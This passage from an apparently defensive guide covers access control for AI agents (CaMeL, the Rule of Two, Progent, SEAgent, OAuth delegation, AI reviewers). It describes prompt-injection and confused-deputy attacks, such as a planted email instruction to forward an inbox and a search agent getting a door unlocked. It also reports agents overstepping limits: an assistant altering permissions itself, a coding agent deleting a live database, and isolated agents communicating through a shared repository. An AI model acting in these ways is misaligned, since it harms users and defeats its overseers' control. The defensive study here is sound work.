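CaMeL also uses more computation. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that, with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, the median task needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens with CaMeL as without a defence. *ToolFence* (2026) attributes CaMeL's longer running time to its several stages, which may include writing a program, rewriting it after errors and making extra calls to the quarantined model.

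CaMeL's restrictions may reduce task success less as models improve. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) extended CaMeL to teams of agents and found that more capable models lost less task success. It also showed that a team can be open to attack even if each agent uses CaMeL, because one agent's untrusted data can reach the next as an instruction.

### The Agents Rule of Two

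Few organisations will build something like CaMeL, and Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler guide. It lists three properties that an agent may have:

- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

Meta wants an agent to have no more than two of these in a single session until there is a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection. An agent that needs all three should at least require a person's approval or another reliable check.

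Meta applies the rule to an email assistant. A developer can restrict the assistant to messages from trusted senders, deny it access to private data, or require a person to check drafts of new mail to untrusted recipients before it sends them. Meta also lets an agent's permissions change during a session. For example, the agent could browse the web and then open internal systems, provided it permanently loses the ability to communicate before opening them.

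Noma's test workflow had all three properties and no human check. One fix would be to restrict whose text the agent reads, using the filters that GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes. A code-review agent can work entirely from code that has already passed review. An agent that sorts incoming issues needs to read what the public writes, so a strict filter would stop it from doing its job. Removing that agent's access to private repositories makes more sense.

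Meta says the rule does not cover an agent's mistakes, invented facts or excessive permissions, or the less serious results of injection, such as misinformation in a response. PocketOS's coding agent, for example, deleted the live database even though, as far as anyone has reported, it had read no hostile text and so had only two of the three properties. The rule supplements least privilege, and an approved design can still fail if a user confirms a warning without reading it.

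The limit to a single session also needs care, because a forged account number saved in a supplier's record remains there after the session ends. The next session would have to treat that record as untrustworthy input, though few people would think of their own supplier list that way.

### Two further patterns from L3M

L3M includes two patterns that limit how much information can cross the boundary between untrusted text and private data. One is for private material that must not get out. A private agent holds a project's source code and has no network access, while a researcher agent can search a few indexes of published papers but can't see the project. The private agent sends the researcher a question by internal mail, such as a request for recent work on a mathematical technique, and the researcher sends back a summary.

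Anything the researcher reveals about the source code must have come through the private agent's messages. Let *S* be the source code, *M* the private agent's messages, *E* everything the researcher sends out, and *Z* the public material. If the messages always total *k* bytes, then:

*I*(*S*; *E* | *Z*) ≤ *I*(*S*; *M* | *Z*) ≤ *H*(*M* | *Z*) ≤ 8*k* bits

*I* measures how much one thing reveals about another, and *H* is how much information the messages can contain, both assuming the public material is already known. The researcher can visit thousands of pages without revealing more than the messages contained.

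If the messages total 100 bytes, the limit is 800 bits. That is too low to allow the theft of a large codebase but high enough to leak a 16-character password, which takes up only 128 bits. The limit also depends on padding the messages to a fixed length and closing every other channel, including shared files and message timing. Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge that the agents' permissions don't prove that these conditions hold and that L3M does not yet enforce a budget on the messages.

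The other pattern, a quarantined reader, keeps untrusted text out of an agent's context. Suppose an agent sorts bug reports that anyone can write. Instead of reading a report, it calls a program that gives the report to a new agent, the reader, which has no access to files or the network. The reader must answer whether the report describes a fault in a particular component. The program accepts only "yes", "no" or "unclear", and treats any other reply as "unclear". The reader can therefore pass on at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits per report, if timing and failures reveal nothing else.

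A hostile report can still produce a wrong answer, and enough wrong answers could hide a real fault. The pattern is also useless if the sorting agent opens the page itself. It suits questions with a short list of possible answers, which excludes jobs like writing a reply to a customer.

Eisenach and colleagues measured how restricting an agent's tools affects its success rate, but they did not test how well any of these patterns stops attacks. On 37 command-line tasks, with three attempts allowed at each, L3M's success rate fell from 41.7% to 27.0% when they removed the command line and left only tools whose effects were reversible or limited in advance. Tight boundaries will probably reduce the number of tasks an agent completes, though not necessarily by that much, because the researchers had not yet tuned L3M for performance.

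### Customers, departments and systems

An accountancy firm with 40 clients could use one agent for all of them, or 40 copies that can each see only one client's books. With separate copies, an instruction hidden in one client's invoice can't expose another client's accounts, and a mistaken deletion affects only one client. The copies can use the same model and instructions, but each needs its own restricted access, because copying an agent usually copies its authority too. A similar boundary between test and live systems would have protected PocketOS.

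The copies also need separate memories. If all 40 copies save notes in one place, text from one client's invoice can turn up in another client's work. Separating the copies does not protect a client whose own agent goes wrong, so a copy that can both edit bank details and make payments may need to be divided further.

Dividing by department can fail when the departments share a resource. Sterling (2026), in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, gives the example of two agents with a joint budget of $100,000. One can spend $45,000 and the other $60,000, and each sees only its own part of the system. If both spend these amounts at once, the total is $105,000, although each agent did only what it was allowed to do.

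Sterling's remedy is to let the agents propose changes but not make them. A central component with access to the whole budget checks each proposal against a list of rules, carries out only those that comply, and records every decision. Sterling proves that this design ensures the rules hold whatever the agents propose, but the component will enforce badly written rules too.

### Deriving roles from the information each task needs

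The four boundaries don't show which tasks belong together. Sterling's preprint, published in June 2026, has a procedure for this. It starts from an ontology, a formal description of the things in a field and the processes that happen to them, which a human expert writes. The rest is simple enough that Sterling leaves it to a language model:

1. List every process.
2. For each process, list everything it has to read or write.
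3. Group the processes whose lists overlap substantially.
4. Make each group a role with access to everything on its members' lists.
5. Check that no role can reach anything its processes don't need. If one can, divide it more finely.

Sterling notes that a single agent could fill all the roles. Narrow roles are good practice because they limit the damage from a faulty step, but the procedure does not strictly require them.

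A company could apply the procedure to its payroll without a full ontology:

| Process | Reads | Writes |
|---|---|---|
| Answer questions about payslips | Employees' emails, payslips | Replies |
| Update bank details | Employees' emails, payroll records | Payroll records |
| Calculate monthly pay | Timesheets, payroll records | Pay list |
| Release salaries | Pay list, payroll records | Bank payments |

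Answering questions about payslips becomes a separate role because it needs no payroll records. The other three processes all use those records, so the procedure could easily put them in one role. That role would pass the final check, since its work requires everything it can access. But it could change the bank account on file for an employee and then pay the salary into the new account.

The procedure limits each role to least privilege but can violate separation of duty, because tasks that use the same records are often the ones that no single role should combine. Sterling's design partly protects against this, since its agents can't change anything directly and the central component can enforce a rule about new bank accounts. A company without such a component has to check each role for dangerous combinations after deriving it.

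### When to stop dividing

A role can always be divided further, but each division adds delay and something else to maintain. A company should divide again only if the new boundary stops a role from causing a harmful outcome or adds a participant needed to cause one. Only outcomes the company has decided an agent shouldn't cause alone should count, because almost any division takes some trivial power away from a role and would otherwise qualify.

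In the payroll example, moving the payslip questions to a separate agent passes the test. Employees' emails can contain anything, and the agent that answers them can no longer pay a salary or edit a bank account.

Having one agent update employees' bank details and another pay salaries works only if the paying agent or a person confirms each new account with the employee, using contact details that the updating agent can't change.

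Suppose someone then proposes splitting the payslip agent into one that answers in English and one that answers in French, both with access to all the payslips. Either could still disclose anyone's salary on its own. The split might improve the French answers, which could justify it, but the company shouldn't count it as a security measure.

By the same rule, the company can merge two roles if the combined role could not cause any new harmful outcome and every necessary participant would still be necessary. Merging them leaves one fewer agent to maintain.

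Boundaries copied from job titles often fail this test. A job title covers work that suits one person's skills and fills their week, so a small company may have a payroll officer who does all four processes in the table. A "payroll agent" modelled on that job would have the power to divert salaries. The company may have been comfortable giving the payroll officer that power because it had known them for 15 years, but it has no such history with the agent.

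Basing roles on an organisation chart can create boundaries that don't restrict access and omit one that matters. Suppose a company gives its marketing, sales and support departments an agent each, and all three agents can read the whole customer database and send email. Each agent can then leak every customer's details. The support agent also reads messages from strangers, so it has all three properties in Meta's rule, but nobody thinks to divide it because the chart shows support as a single department.

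Some software for building teams of agents copies only the job titles from an organisation chart. Eisenach and colleagues note that frameworks such as AutoGen and MetaGPT coordinate agents through dialogue and role prompts, without giving each agent distinct authority. An organisation chart is more useful for choosing human approvers, because it often shows who has the right to authorise a payment or release a file.

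## Giving each role its own identity and permissions

A role restricts an agent only if the systems the agent uses enforce it. In the payroll example, the agent that answers questions about payslips should only read employees' emails and payslips and send replies. If the agent runs on the company's account for the whole payroll system, it can still pay salaries. The payroll system, the mail server and the bank each have to identify the agent separately and reject any request outside its job.

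### From a job description to enforced permissions

The company starts by giving the payslip agent its own identity, an entry in the company's directory with credentials that no other agent or person uses. If two agents share an identity, the bank can't tell them apart, so it can't give them different permissions, and the company can't shut one out without shutting out the other. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend that each agent have its own cryptographic keys or certificates so that it can prove which agent it is.

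Many organisations let an agent use an employee's account instead. NIST, the US government's standards institute, criticised this in *Back to the Future*, a blog post of 27 August 2026. According to Biometric Update's *NIST, European telcos converge on identity as foundation for agentic AI*, the post treats the practice as an old mistake that has returned with agents, along with permanent tokens, overly broad access and too many requests for human approval. When an agent uses an employee's login, the log shows that the employee's account opened a record. As FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* points out, it doesn't show whether the employee opened it, the agent opened it for the employee, or the agent took an unexpected route to finish its task.

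An agent that runs on someone's own computer, under that person's login, causes the same problem. *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, from the Japanese technology site @IT, reports that NIST expects people to keep using such agents. NIST therefore suggests running them in a strict sandbox, which confines a program to a few files and connections.

Each identity also needs a named human owner, who approves changes to its permissions and deals with any problems. Naming a whole team, such as "the accounts team", works poorly because each member can assume that somebody else is watching. Microsoft's *Governance and security for AI agents across the organization* recommends a single registry that records every agent's owner, purpose, platform and access. The six agencies add that organisations should regularly compare the registry with the agents actually running, and deny access to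 any agent or key that is not in it.

The next step is to list the allowed tools. The payslip agent needs one tool to read the payroll mailbox, one to fetch a payslip and one to send a reply. A general tool for querying the payroll database would also work, but it would give the agent access to everybody's bank details. The agencies recommend approving specific versions of each tool, since an update can add operations that nobody has reviewed.

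A tool list doesn't specify which payslips the agent may fetch. Microsoft recommends limiting permissions by resource, data and operation. For this agent, those limits might look as follows.

| Limit | What the payslip agent may use | What this rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Resource | The payslip archive and the payroll mailbox | The bank and the rest of the payroll system |
| Data | Payslips of the employee who asked, from the last two years | Other people's pay |
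| Operation | Reading payslips and replying to the employee's work address | Edits, bulk exports and mail to outside addresses |

The agent should use these permissions through short-lived credentials. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* recommends credentials that expire after 15 to 60 minutes. If PocketOS's token had expired that quickly, it would have been useless by the time the coding agent found it in an unrelated file. Microsoft advises keeping the agent's identity stable and time-limiting its permissions, because creating a new identity for every task would make the registry very hard to maintain.

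Making credentials expire restrains an agent less if it can get a new one whenever it asks. The service that issues them therefore has to check that the agent has a current reason for one, such as an open query from an employee.

The system that holds the resource has to check the caller's identity and permissions at every call. Microsoft warns against assuming that the program coordinating the agents has already done this, because an attacker can use any service that skips the check. Checks in the agent's own software can still catch mistakes early, but they cover only the calls that pass through that software.

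### One request from start to finish

Vivek Vuppala, who develops AI products for businesses, was testing an assistant that could file requests for access to company data. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and that the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, the assistant skipped the request and tried to change the permissions itself, though nobody had attacked it or told it to do this.

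In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, Vuppala illustrates a safer design with a hypothetical employee, Emily, who asks an assistant for permission to view a dashboard about a customer called Acme. The design relies on two extensions of OAuth, a common standard that lets one program use another on a person's behalf.

OAuth Token Exchange lets a program trade one token for another. The assistant presents the token from Emily's sign-in together with one that identifies the assistant, and receives a token that names both of them. Rich Authorization Requests lets a program ask for one action on one resource, where an ordinary request might ask for something as broad as "manage dashboards". Emily's request could then go through these steps:

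1. The workflow finds Emily's account in the analytics application and looks up the dashboard in a catalogue of those she is allowed to know about. If two match, it asks her to choose.
2. A policy check confirms that Emily works on the Acme account and may ask for viewing access.
3. The assistant shows Emily exactly what it will submit, and she confirms it.
4. The authorisation server issues a token that names Emily, the assistant, the dashboard and a single permitted action, which is to submit one request for viewing access. Suppose the token expires after 15 minutes.
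5. The request system compares the token with the submission, accepts it once and returns a tracking number. If the reply gets lost and the assistant retries, it receives the same number and doesn't create a second request.
6. The designated approver agrees. A separate program, the provisioning service, reads the approved details from the workflow's record, without relying on anything the assistant reports. It checks that Emily still works on the Acme account and that the approver still has authority over the dashboard, and then grants the access.

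If Emily asks the assistant to grant the access directly, the application refuses. The assistant's own connection can only check permissions, and the assistant has no access to the credential that can change them. Emily's sign-in and confirmation are genuine, but they don't give the assistant administrator rights.

The quick alternative is to let the assistant use a service account that it shares with other programs and that has an administrator's permissions. The table compares the records each arrangement would leave.

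| | Separate identities and a single-action token | Shared administrator account |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked | Emily | Not recorded |
| Which program acted | The assistant filed the request, and the provisioning service granted it | Any program that uses the account |
| What the assistant could do | Submit one request about one dashboard | Anything an administrator can do |
| When that ended | After one use, or after 15 minutes | When somebody changes the account's credentials |
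| Who approved the access | The named approver | Not recorded |

The shared account's log would show only that an administrator gave Emily access, which looks normal. If someone asked a year later why she could see Acme's data, they couldn't find the reason in the log.

The logs are also more trustworthy when the agent can't edit them. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga recommends relying on the receiving system's log and treating the agent's account of its actions as unverified.

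If the assistant can press its own "confirm" button, the record of Emily's confirmation doesn't prove that she confirmed anything, so for riskier requests Vuppala recommends a step the assistant can't perform, such as a passkey tap on her phone. Somebody could also steal the token during the 15 minutes it is valid. DPoP, another extension of OAuth, reduces this risk by tying a token to a key that the legitimate caller holds.

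The organisation has to decide what Emily may delegate, and the application has to enforce that decision. Neither Token Exchange nor Rich Authorization Requests sets those limits. On 27 October, NIST published ten design principles for agent identity, which include keeping what an agent is permitted to do separate from what it decides to try. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten.

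### When an approval outlives its reasons

In another of the six agencies' scenarios, an organisation uses an agent to sort customers' support tickets and look up their accounts. It adds another company's scheduling component without properly reviewing the component's permissions, and grants broad access when the system starts. The system stores that approval, and the agent keeps relying on it. An attacker who later takes over the scheduling component can therefore use sensitive account-management functions that should require a new check for each request. The agents that handle billing and refunds are poorly isolated from the support agent, so the attacker moves on to them, reads data and manipulates payments.

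The stored approval recorded a decision made at start-up. By the time of the attack, somebody else controlled the component, but nothing made the system decide again. The agencies call this a stale "allow" decision. They recommend that a central service allow or deny every request while the agent is running, and that agents prove their identity again before each privileged call.

Short-lived credentials reduce the problem but don't remove it. Suppose the support agent gets a token at 9:00, and the security team discovers the attack and withdraws the agent's permissions at 9:10. If the account system checks only whether the token is genuine and unexpired, a 60-minute token will work for another 50 minutes and a 15-minute token for another five. If the system also checks the agent's current permissions at every call, access ends at 9:10.

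Checking every call would not have been enough in this scenario, however, because each check would have found the same broad permission and allowed the request until somebody discovered the attack. The check has to depend on something that differs between proper and improper requests. For instance, the account system could require an open ticket from the customer whose account the agent wants to change. The attacker could then reach only customers with open tickets, provided the compromised component couldn't create tickets itself.

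A central decision service can also fail. If the account system allows every request during an outage, an attacker has a reason to cause one, but refusing every request makes customers wait. Refusal is the better default for account changes, and it matches the agencies' advice that agents should stop and refer uncertain cases to a person. A company might reasonably still allow requests to look up its own opening hours during an outage.

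### Fixed permissions and permissions computed for each task

A fixed role has to cover every task its agent might receive. Any employee may ask about a payslip, so a fixed role for the payslip agent grants access to everyone's payslips, even though each query concerns only one person. Such roles also tend to grow, because people add permissions for new tasks and rarely remove old ones.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that instead sets permissions separately for each task. The system sits between an agent and its tools and checks every tool call against a policy, a list of rules about which tools the agent may use and with what inputs. It blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the first policy from the user's request, before the agent has read any outside material, and can propose changes as the agent learns more.

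Ordinary software then classifies each proposed change. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of tool calls that the current policy *P* allows, and *A*(*P*′) the set that the proposed policy *P*′ allows. The change is a narrowing if

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

which means that the new policy allows nothing the old one didn't. Progent uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, to test this. It applies narrowings automatically. Any other change is an expansion and needs approval, either from a person or under a rule that the user has set.

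In the researchers' example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice:

1. The first policy allows only a search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of the user's recent mail, posted to the user's account on the messaging service Slack. The model proposes adding tools to read mail, look up the account and post a message. This is an expansion, so it waits for approval.
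3. The agent learns that the user's Slack name is "alice". The model proposes allowing messages only to that name, and Progent applies the narrowing at once.
4. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The policy has no rule that allows sending email, so Progent blocks the call and returns an error message, and the agent goes on to post the summary.

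If the planted text had also fooled the model that writes the policies, that model would have proposed permission to send email. The solver would have classified the proposal as an expansion, and the approver could have refused it.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, the benchmark also used for CaMeL, with GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer. The table shows how often attacks succeeded.

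| Setting | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| No Progent | 39.9% |
| First policy only, with no updates | 2.5% |
| Updates, with every expansion accepted | 1.0% |
| Updates, with every expansion refused | Slightly below 1.0% |
| A person reviews the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

In the setting that accepted every expansion, the agents completed about as many ordinary tasks with Progent as without it. On a second benchmark, ASB, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%, again with little effect on ordinary tasks. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools.

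The headline result of 1.0% comes from a setting that accepted every expansion, meant to represent a careless user. The solver's check couldn't block anything in that setting, so the result mostly reflects how well GPT-4o wrote the policies. The guarantee that permissions never grow without approval is useful in practice only if the approver sometimes refuses. Only 6% of the updates were expansions, so a person might have time to read them properly.

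Progent lowered the attack rate by fewer percentage points when the agent's model was already hard to deceive. With Claude Sonnet 4, the rate fell from 6.8% to 0.5%. In a team of one coordinator and six specialist agents, Progent stopped more than 95% of the attacks that had previously succeeded. The researchers used one policy for the whole team because all the agents worked for the same user. Progent can give each agent its own policy, but this experiment didn't test that.

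*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent because people make mistakes when writing policies by hand, and because text planted in a tool's results may cause an update to loosen the limits. The solver helps with the second problem only when the approver recognises a bad expansion.

Permissions computed for a task also depend on interpreting that task correctly. Progent assumes that the user's request is honest, so if an impostor asks the payslip agent to send an employee's payslips to an outside address, a model could write a policy that allows it. Progent also doesn't stop attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, such as a web page that persuades a shopping agent to prefer one product over another. When it runs as a separate program between an agent and its outside tools, it can't check tools built into the agent.

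A company can use fixed and computed permissions together, so that each limits the other's errors. The fixed role sets the most the agent may ever do, the task narrows it, and the user's own permissions narrow it further:

allowed = role's permissions ∩ task's permissions ∩ user's permissions

Suppose employee 208 asks about her March payslip. If the model misreads the number and produces a permission to view employee 209's payslip, the payslip system blocks the request because employee 208 has no right to see it. If planted text leads the model to add permission to pay salaries, the agent's role doesn't allow it. AWS's guidance describes a similar arrangement, with broad limits on the account the agent runs under and narrower ones for each operation and user. AWS also recommends an upper limit on the agent's permissions that still applies if somebody changes its policies.

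The task's permissions don't always have to come from a language model. If employees sign in to a form to send their queries, a short program can take the employee number from the sign-in and the month from a menu. A model is useful when the necessary steps become clear only during the work, as with Alice's email.

In its August post, NIST suggests something similar for people who get too many approval requests to read. According to @IT, it points to work on approving in advance a "flight plan" that limits an agent's actions, so that people don't have to approve each step.

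### Review, expiry and retirement

Permissions that were right when a company granted them can become wrong as its work changes. Help Net Security's *How to use NIST and ISO frameworks to govern AI agents* (2026) recommends that temporary agents expire automatically and that companies regularly justify long-lived agents' access. An expiry date prevents a forgotten agent from keeping its permissions indefinitely. If someone still needs the agent, they will notice when it stops working.

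AWS recommends a quarterly review to find unused access. Its software can compare an agent's permissions with the logs and propose a policy containing only the permissions the agent has used. This is a useful start, but an owner should read the proposal before accepting it. Three months of summer logs won't show that the payslip agent sends tax certificates every January, so the policy could omit a permission the agent needs. If the agent has been reading the wrong people's payslips, the policy will also preserve that access.

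AWS also warns against adding permissions whenever an agent reports an access error. The error may mean the limit is working as intended, so the owner should find out why the agent attempted the call before allowing it. Emily's assistant would have produced this kind of error.

A quarterly schedule is too slow for some changes. Microsoft recommends requiring new approval whenever a workflow changes materially, which should include adding a tool or data source. A new model should also be reviewed, even if permissions stay the same, because a more capable model may find routes that the old one missed. Microsoft also advises reviewing all of an agent's permissions together to catch dangerous combinations.

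As well as reviewing access regularly, a company needs to be able to withdraw it immediately. Kiteworks' *CISA Drew the Red Lines on Agentic AI* reports that 60% of organisations cannot quickly terminate a misbehaving agent and 63% cannot enforce limits on the purposes for which agents act. These figures come from Kiteworks' own survey, and the company sells data-security products, so they are weak evidence of the exact levels. A company can test whether it can withdraw access quickly by practising. Microsoft recommends rehearsing how to disable an agent's identity, replace its credentials and undo its most likely mistakes.

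To retire a role, the owner should disable its identity, cancel its tokens, delete its stored keys, remove its permissions from every system that granted them, and remove any scheduled job that starts the agent. It is sensible to leave the identity disabled for a few weeks before deleting it, in case a forgotten process depended on it, and to keep the logs for longer. The payroll system must also stop accepting the payslip agent's key, because a copy in a configuration file on somebody's laptop would still work after the company deleted its main copy.

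## Passing work between roles without rejoining their authority

The payslip agent in the payroll example can't change a bank account, but it can send a message to an agent that can. Dividing an agent always creates messages like this, because the roles still have to finish the job together. If the agent that updates bank details carries out every request from the payslip agent, the payslip agent can in practice change bank accounts, so separating their permissions has achieved very little.

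If one role can get another to misuse its permissions, the system has the confused deputy problem, with two agents in place of the customer and compiler in the original example. Authority can also rejoin through an approver that accepts whatever it receives, or through a shared memory if one role saves a stranger's text there and another later follows it as an instruction.

### One request through three roles

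Suppose the company has a payslip agent, a records agent that updates bank details, and a pay agent that releases salaries. Someone posing as employee 208 emails the payroll mailbox and asks for her salary to go to a new account.

1. The payslip agent reads the email. It has no permission to change the account, so it tells the records agent that employee 208 has a new one.
2. The records agent has the permission, and the message comes from another of the company's own agents. It saves the new account number.
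3. On payday, the pay agent reads the number from the payroll record and sends the salary there.

All three agents stay within their permissions, yet someone who could only send an email has diverted a salary.

The request should stop at step 2, because the records agent is the first role that can change anything. A check there would show that the request is based on an email and that employee 208 never signed in to make it. The payslip agent might notice something odd at step 1, but it has just read the impostor's text, so the company shouldn't depend on its judgement. The last chance to stop the request is step 3, where the pay agent should already be confirming any new account with the employee before it pays.

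*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows the same pattern in a simulated home. An agent that could only search the web sent a message to the other agents, and a smart-lock agent responded by unlocking the front door, which it had permission to do. The researchers reproduced the problem on other software for building teams of agents. In their main example the search agent came from an untrustworthy source, but they found that a legitimate one could send the same message after reading a hostile web page.

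### Rules for the hand-off

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend strict boundaries and controls on hand-offs between agents. For the payroll company, that would mean five rules.

The first is a fixed format, like the order number and listed reason in the refund example. The payslip agent should only be able to send the records agent a reference number and a request type from a short list. It shouldn't fill in the account number, since it could only copy one from an email.

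The hand-off must also carry the original requester's identity. Without it, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a task that the company's coding agent passes to a subagent looks fully authorised even if the user never asked for it, because the instruction arrives where a user's message would normally be. Anthropic therefore has another model check each task when the agent delegates it, while it is still recognisable as the agent's own choice. The model checks again when the subagent finishes, in case something the subagent read misled it. If the second check finds a problem, the main agent still receives the results, with a warning attached.

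As with Emily's dashboard request, the employee's identity should come from a sign-in token that no agent can alter. If nobody signed in, the records agent has no requester to check and should refuse.

Authority should only shrink as it passes down the chain. Let *G*₀ be everything employee 208 may ask for, *G*₁ the part she grants for this task, and *G*₂ the part that reaches the records agent. Then:

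*G*₂ ⊆ *G*₁ ⊆ *G*₀

Employee 208 may change her own bank account, so she can grant permission for one such change. The payslip agent can carry the grant but can't use it, because its role doesn't include bank details. It also can't add anything that would extend the grant to employee 209's account. The records agent can do only what both *G*₂ and its own role allow.

Michael Scott, security chief of the data-security company Immuta, argues for the same limit in Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months*. He wants the next agent to have only the access its task needs, and security teams to be able to trace an action back to the original request. The six agencies add that agents should start their own delegations only with approval, an expiry time and a record of who granted what to whom.

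The records agent's system has to check for itself whether employee 208 is signed in and whether she submitted this change. The agencies recommend that agents authenticate one another on every call, and that each message carry proof that nobody has altered or replayed it. These measures would stop a stranger from posing as the payslip agent, but they wouldn't stop the impostor's request, because the payslip agent did send it.

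Finally, an approval should cover one exact action. Anthropic tested its checking model on 52 real cases in which a coding agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and the model let through about nine (17%). In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

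A legitimate change of account could produce the following record.

| Entry | Contents | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Request type | Change of bank account | The payslip agent, from a fixed list |
| Requester | Employee 208 | Her sign-in |
| Old and new accounts | Both numbers in full | The payroll record and the form she submitted |
| Permitted action | One change to her own account | The service that issues permissions |
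| Expiry | 5 p.m. today | The service that issues permissions |
| Approval | Her confirmation of both numbers | A call to the phone number already on file |

Only the request type comes from a language model. Editing the new account number after the call should cancel the approval, as with L3M's file approvals.

### Following the whole chain

Checking each hand-off separately can miss a problem that is visible only across the whole chain of hand-offs. Ji and colleagues built SEAgent, which tracks the whole chain. It uses mandatory access control, in which the system enforces central rules that the agents can't change.

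Their model of an agent system contains users, agents, tools and databases. An agent receives users' requests, tools' results and text from databases, and it responds with tool calls and messages to other agents. For a request *q*, let *T_q* be the smallest set of actions that fulfils it. An agent escalates its privileges if it takes any action *τ* outside that set:

*τ* ∉ *T_q*

Messages count as actions, so the search agent oversteps when it asks for the door to be opened, even if the door stays locked. The researchers acknowledge that *T_q* is usually unknown in advance, so SEAgent relies on rules about where information came from and which tool it is about to affect.

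While the agents work, SEAgent maintains a graph with an arrow for each message, tool call and result. Every tool, agent and database has labels, which a language model proposes and a person corrects. A tool's labels include how sensitive its operation is. An agent is labeled either "trusted" or "unfiltered", meaning nobody has verified it. Before a tool runs, SEAgent checks the graph against its policies.

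| Line | What it specifies | Policy against untrusted agents |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Whether to deny, allow or ask the user | Deny |
| Path | The route the information takes | From agent A, through anything, to tool B |
| Rule | The labels that trigger the policy | A is unfiltered, and B's sensitivity is above low |

In the smart-lock case, the path runs from the search agent through the lock agent to the tool that opens the door. The lock agent is trusted and has the necessary permission, but SEAgent blocks the call because the path starts with an unverified agent. A payroll company could write a similar policy to block any path from an outside email to the tool that changes bank details.

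Memory makes such paths harder to follow. If SEAgent cleared its graph after each request but let the agents remember everything, a web page read on Monday could cause a tool call on Tuesday without the graph showing the connection. SEAgent therefore clears the agents' memory along with the graph, and keeps a separate store for each agent that holds past requests and tool results, each labeled with its source. When a later task needs a stored entry, SEAgent retrieves it and restores its connections in the graph.

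Such controls cover only known channels, so separate agents are not isolated if they share a channel that was missed. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, METR (2026) found that during a test, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged over 70,000 messages and files through a shared software repository.

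### How well SEAgent worked

Ji and colleagues tested security on AgentDojo and an extended version of InjecAgent, both benchmarks of planted instructions. They tested task success on API-Bank, where an agent has to call the right tools, and on simulated travel and mortgage jobs for teams of agents.

| Test | Without SEAgent | With SEAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, AgentDojo | 39.14% | 0% |
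| Successful attacks, InjecAgent (range across categories) | 7.19% to 80.00% | 0% |
| Correct calls, one tool | 70.33% | 74.73% |
| Correct calls, two tools | 79.27% | 71.34% |
| Correct calls, three or more tools | 63.43% | 67.91% |
| Goals met, travel team | 71.97% | 74.24% |
| Goals met, mortgage team | 52.46% | 63.11% |

The API-Bank figures in the table come from runs without SEAgent's memory. In a separate comparison with the memory on, SEAgent averaged 68.29% correctness, against 72.97% for an unprotected agent. On two-tool tasks, it scored 50.00% against 74.39%. But in the team tests, the memory reduced token use by about a third on travel jobs and 39% on mortgage jobs, because agents reread less of their history.

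The zeros are impressive, but they depend on correct labels and on policies that suit the attacks. The researchers ran the team tests without labels or enforced policies, so the results don't show how often the policies would block legitimate work between agents. The smart-lock case is the only evidence for the defence against confused deputies, since the researchers knew of no large benchmark for it.

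One of the policies blocks any moderately or highly sensitive change that follows from unverified outside text. An online shop that labelled its tools this way would stop its agent from refunding customers who write in. The policies raised two false alarms in the API-Bank tests, both when an agent consulted Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, which seems unwise because almost anyone can edit it.

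SEAgent also allows any action that no policy covers, including those the policy writers overlooked. When a policy requires asking the user, the user can permanently allow the same pattern. A company should block serious actions that no policy covers and limit who can grant permanent exceptions. The study also assumes that agents overstep only when hostile input prompts them to, which excludes accidents like the one at PocketOS.

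### Whether an AI reviewer is independent

Many designs end with a second AI model that approves or refuses what the first proposes. Under Chen and colleagues' measure, such a reviewer counts as a full participant however well it reviews, but a reviewer that tends to make the same errors as the first agent will miss them.

A model is a poor reviewer of its own work. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, had 37 models solve problems and judge solutions on nine benchmarks. They measured how much a reviewer would help if the solver kept trying until the reviewer accepted an answer:

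gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct

Models gained least from checking their own answers, somewhat more from a reviewer in the same family, and most from one in a different family. Models that were better at solving problems were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or from other models in their family. Reviewers helped most with mathematics and logic.

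These results favour using a reviewer model from another company, but the models tested were all open, with at most 72 billion parameters, and the strongest models may differ less from one another. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. The more accurate the models were, the more their errors coincided, even when they had different makers and designs.

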